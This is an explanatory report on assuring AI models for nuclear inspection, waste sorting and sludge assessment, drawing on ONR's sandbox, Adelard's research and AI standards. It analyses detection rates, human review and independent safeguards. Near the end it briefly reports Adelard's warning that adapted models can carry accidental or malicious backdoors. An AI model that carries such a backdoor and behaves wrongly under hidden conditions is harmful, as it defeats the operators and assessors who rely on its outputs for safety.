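Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C want two models to do the first reading of weld radiographs. One would find defects and the other would grade them. A radiographer now does this reading, looking for pores, wormholes (long gas channels) and places where the metal did not fuse. A missed defect could lead to a leak of radioactive material. ONR calls the 90/95 target for actionable defects the current industry standard.

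The system reports an actionable defect only if both models handle it correctly, so the target has to apply to the pair. If each model handles 95% of actionable defects correctly and their errors are independent, the pair finds about 90% (0.95 × 0.95). If each handles only 90% correctly, the pair may find as few as 81%. A safety case with separate trials for the two models would not show this drop.

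In ONR's problem statement, the radiographer reviews every film with an actionable defect and looks at cleared films only periodically, but in its summary of the application, the radiographer only samples the software's decisions. With full review of actionable films, a person confirms each repair before a welder starts grinding, whereas with sampling alone, most repairs would go ahead on the software's decision. Repairing a sound weld costs money and can introduce new defects. In neither description does ONR say who looks at films whose defects the software calls acceptable, although a serious defect wrongly placed in that group is as dangerous as one on a cleared film. A real safety case would have to specify which films people will read, because the software's requirements depend on it. The developers also have to test the models on normal films, which their test set leaves out.

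Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services, which is decommissioning older British reactor sites, brought the waste proposals. One is for the software that sorts intermediate-level waste from less radioactive material. It detects about 80% of the items it should and would replace staff picking out particular items by eye. A gamma detector that uses no AI would check its picks. The aim is to sort faster than the manual process while matching its record of putting no items in the wrong category.

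The detector measures radiation and the software classifies by appearance, so the two are independent, but the detector never measures the items the software misses. If the software detected 80% of 1,000 intermediate-level items, 200 would stay with the low-level waste. Measuring everything left in the low-level stream would check for these items. If that measurement caught 95% of them, ten would still get through, so the software would have to improve as well.

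An error count of zero is also an awkward requirement. ONR doesn't report how many items the count covers. After 300 items without an error, an operator can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 items without an error. The operator needs to choose a maximum error rate and then show that the new process meets it.

The sludge software would only advise the qualified person who decides how full to make a storage container. A neural network outlines each drop in the video, and established formulas turn the changing outline into an estimate of shear strength, which indicates how runny the sludge is. Limiting the network to drawing outlines is sensible because anyone watching the video can see whether an outline is wrong.

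The target is at least two correct drops in every set of three. If the system gets 90% of single drops right and its errors are independent, about one set in 36 fails. At 80%, about one in ten fails. These errors may well not be independent, since the three drops may share the same lighting and sludge. If glare spoils all three, measuring three drops is no better than measuring one. The developers also have to define what counts as correct, for example an estimate within 20% of the true shear strength. They expect to train the network on a test rig that drops materials of known properties. The rig would supply true values but might not look much like a real waste tank.

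The qualified person's decision is a safeguard only if they have another way to judge the sludge, such as a laboratory sample or experience with the same tank. Otherwise, they have little reason to depart from the number on the screen.

### Compatible with the rules, but hard to prove

ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposed approaches would be incompatible with existing regulation. In the same report, it summarises research it commissioned from Adelard, a safety consultancy. Research has not yet identified suitable ways to assure safety and security where an AI failure would have significant consequences.

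These findings concern different questions. British nuclear law mostly sets goals, such as reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable, and leaves the method to the operator. Few technologies would be incompatible with such a law, so the sandbox's finding roughly means that companies may try to make a safety case. ONR also says it had limited information and that whether either use meets the safety requirements will depend on detailed design.

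Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) examines whether anyone can produce the evidence for an AI safety case. It starts from how the British nuclear industry justifies conventional safety software. The operator shows that the developers followed good practice at every stage, and an independent team then tests and analyses the finished product. Both parts are weaker for a trained model. Good practice in conventional software connects each requirement to a piece of the design, but no one can identify which weights in a network implement a given requirement. Testers of conventional software concentrate on boundary values because the program behaves predictably between them, whereas a network can fail far from any boundary. Adelard concludes that no one can currently show an AI component to be as reliable as conventional software, except perhaps in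 the simplest applications.

This affects inspection less than Adelard's wording might suggest, because inspection has a lower standard of proof. An engineer might require a protection system to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, and demonstrating that by testing alone takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Inspection engineers commonly accept 90% detection because people using probes often do no better, and demonstrating that rate takes 29 defects without a miss. A blind trial can therefore provide the customary evidence for an inspection model.

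Adelard's point that nobody can list in advance the inputs on which a model will fail still applies to inspection. If the invented model misses a patch because of the patch's shape, it will probably miss it again next year, so five annual surveys don't reduce the chance of missing it every time to 0.05⁵. If the model does miss it every year, the patch stays closed for five years and has a 23% chance of leaking in that time.

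The regulator and its consultants agree that the safety case must cover the whole arrangement of software, instruments and people. Adelard expects any justification to rest mainly on the wider system. ONR notes that other steps in the workflow partly made up for the model's failures in some of the sandbox proposals. It also reports signs that suitable system designs may allow operators to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications. The sandbox excluded models that continue to learn in service, and Adelard thinks justifying such models is infeasible in most cases.

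They also agree on starting with low-risk uses. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) proposes beginning with systems that pose minimal safety risk, such as maintenance predictions, and then moving on to systems whose failures other equipment or people can contain. It places the nuclear industry early in the first of three phases. ONR also wants a gradual move towards uses with more autonomy and greater safety significance.

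Adelard says any change to the training process probably requires complete revalidation, since even the order of the training data can alter the model. ONR recommends a less strict, proportionate assessment of changes. Both approaches are reasonable if the operator distinguishes retraining from changes elsewhere, such as a replacement probe.

### Safeguards that don't depend on the model

Adelard sets out three arguments that an operator can make about the wider system.

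| Argument | Example from the invented pipework |
|---|---|
| The system can tolerate a wrong answer | A miss on a cold-water line leads to a puddle and a repair |
| Something else prevents the harm | A reviewer or a second method finds what the model missed |
| The risk removed is greater than the risk added | Crews avoid more injuries from scaffolding than the extra leaks cause |

Even if the system can tolerate wrong answers, the operator still has to show that the model does something useful. Adelard points out that a random number generator would also be safe if every possible output were harmless.

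This gives the operator a reason to limit the envelope by the consequences of an error as well as by the quality of the signal. Adelard distinguishes the region where a system works well from the region where it remains safe, and recommends an envelope that lies inside both. On a line carrying toxic gas, the decay curves may be as clear as on any other, so the model may be accurate, but the operator may still decide that it should never clear a place there by itself. The survey's envelope table needs a row for what the pipe carries, which it currently lacks.

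The *Route Map* also grades risk by how easily people or other equipment can notice a failure. If a failure has a minor effect on a safety function, Adelard rates the risk low when the failure is detectable and medium when it isn't. If the effect is significant, the ratings rise to medium and high. In the survey, misses count as undetectable unless somebody reads the cleared curves.

Adelard advises against relying heavily on software to detect data unlike the training data, and against treating a model's confidence value as a probability. In the survey, a trial on 145 unusual readings supports the claim that the detector refuses wire netting, galvanised jackets and the other three conditions tested, but not the claim that it catches unfamiliar data in general. Checks with a tape measure and a magnet support stronger claims about the conditions they cover, because their results don't depend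 on anything the model learned. Adelard also suggests changing the surroundings instead of the software, for instance by installing lights so that photographs are always bright enough. The pipework operator could do something similar by ordering stainless steel whenever a jacket needs replacing.

A reviewer who reads the same curve as the model is only partly independent of it. Both are subject to the averaging problem, and both will go wrong if the technician measured the wrong pipe. Radiography avoids the averaging problem, but a wrong pipe tag can still mislead it. An engineer can test a safeguard's independence by listing single faults (a worn probe, a wrong label, a bad calibration point) and marking which would defeat both the model and the safeguard.

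Stripping every place periodically, whatever the model's score, is a simple safeguard that needs no software. If the invented operator stripped a different tenth of its places each year, no miss could last more than ten years. This would cost £1 million a year, and a severe place that stayed closed for the full ten years would have a 40% chance of leaking. A three-year interval would cut that chance to 14% but cost over £3 million a year. The operator could reserve short intervals for the lines where a leak could kill somebody.

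### What the standards and the law ask for

An assessor would normally begin by checking a safety case against recognised standards, but in March 2026 Adelard judged that AI standards were not yet mature enough to be a solid basis for assessing a deployed system. Several bodies have nevertheless published guidance on conditions of use and human intervention.

Bureau Veritas, a French classification society that sets technical rules for ships and offshore structures, published *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* in 2025. Its vocabulary can cause confusion because it calls the conditions for safe operation the "operational design domain" and uses "operational envelope" for a wider range of conditions that includes degraded states, in which something has failed but work can continue without immediate risk. It also defines two states outside that envelope: a fall-back state, in which safeguards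 have brought the system to a minimum-risk condition, and a contingency state, in which they have failed to do so.

If the detector crashed in the invented survey, the operator would fall back to sending every reading to desk review until someone repaired it. If the reviewers then couldn't keep up and severe places were waiting for months, the operator would need its contingency plan, perhaps to strip the oldest lines without waiting for a reading. An operator can easily write the fall-back procedure and forget the contingency plan.

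One sandbox session covered AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. It covers each stage of development, from the whole system's safety requirements through data, training and testing to deployment, and provides a pattern for the argument at each stage. It is the closest match to the claims structure above.

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these that is law. Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems, and related articles cover instructions and the duties of organisations that use these systems.

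| Source | Status | Conditions of use | Human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIQ's Recommended Practice 13 | Nuclear industry guidance, 2021 | A qualification is valid only within its defined boundaries | The less a person reads, the more of the model's work the operator has to qualify |
| Bureau Veritas | New guidance note, October 2025 | Normal, degraded, fall-back and contingency states | Manual procedures after a failure; human oversight forms part of the assessment |
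| AMLAS | Voluntary method, 2021 | Developers describe the operating environment first and check in service that their assumptions still hold | The wider system's safety requirements determine how much depends on the model and how much on people |
| EU AI Act | Law since August 2024; main high-risk duties not yet in force | Instructions have to state the intended purpose, accuracy and known risks | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, resist automation bias, override an output and stop the system |

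DNV's RP-0671, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), applies to whole systems that contain AI, not only those used in inspection. Operators must support their claims about a system with evidence, including claims about its conditions of use and the human role. The Lloyd's Register guidance note is specific to inspection and keeps responsibility for the outcome with qualified people and organisations. Bureau Veritas excludes machine learning built into larger systems from its scope. This is a serious limit for inspection, because the model is nearly always one part of a procedure, and ONR and Adelard expect most of the safety argument to concern the larger system.

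*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law, in effect since 27 July 2026, moved the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. Whether the Act covers an inspection model depends on its use. The high-risk list includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so software that clears a gas main may qualify while the same software in a refinery may not. A British operator is outside the Act unless it supplies the system, or uses its results, in the EU.

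Article 14 of the Act does not contain the three levels of oversight (human in command, in the loop or on the loop) that Adelard attributes to the Act. Those terms appear in ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019. Anyone who cites the Act in a safety case should therefore read the article itself.

### Questions for an assessor

An assessor who rejects a proposal to let a model filter what analysts read may still accept a narrower envelope, or use of the model as an aid while analysts read everything. ONR advises operators who start with strict controls to design the facility so that they can relax them later.

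The operator and the assessor should agree beforehand on what result would justify relaxing a control. Suppose reviewers read every cleared curve in the first year, on lines where a leak would do little harm. A model that still detects 95% of severe places would leave about four misses for them to find, and one that detects 85% would leave about 12. If full reading stops only when reviewers find seven misses or fewer, the better model passes about 94% of the time and the worse one about 7%. Without a rule, a manager who wants to save £433,000 a year is likely to treat most results as good enough to stop full reading.

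The operator's organisation needs assessing as well as the software. ONR expects an operator to be an "intelligent customer", able to judge a supplier's product and understand how it fails, and notes that the operator remains legally accountable regardless of the contract. The operator should secure access to the training data before signing the contract. Networks that a supplier has adapted from someone else's model need particular care. Adelard warns that such models can contain accidental or malicious backdoors, which make them behave wrongly in specific circumstances. Adelard also thinks people who oversee AI need, in a sense, to be able to do the task themselves.

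| Question | Answers that should worry the assessor |
|---|---|
| What does a person read, and what does nobody read? | "There is always a human in the loop", or descriptions that differ between documents |
| Where did the required detection rate come from? | "It's the industry standard", with no estimate of how many defects would remain |
| How does the crew know on the day that a place is inside the envelope? | "The software will warn us" |
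| How many different defects were in the trial, and who chose them? | Thousands of images made from a few dozen defects, or a choice made by the developers |
| What happens to a referred reading? | No named reviewer, no time limit, or a rule that the model's score stands if the queue is too long |
| Which single fault would defeat both the model and the safeguard? | "None", with no list of the faults considered |
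| How would you find out about a miss, and how soon? | "We haven't had any", from an operator that never checks cleared places |
| What can change without a new trial? | "The supplier handles updates", or "we retrain it regularly with the latest data" |
| Could you carry on without the model next month? | "We no longer have enough people who can read the curves" |
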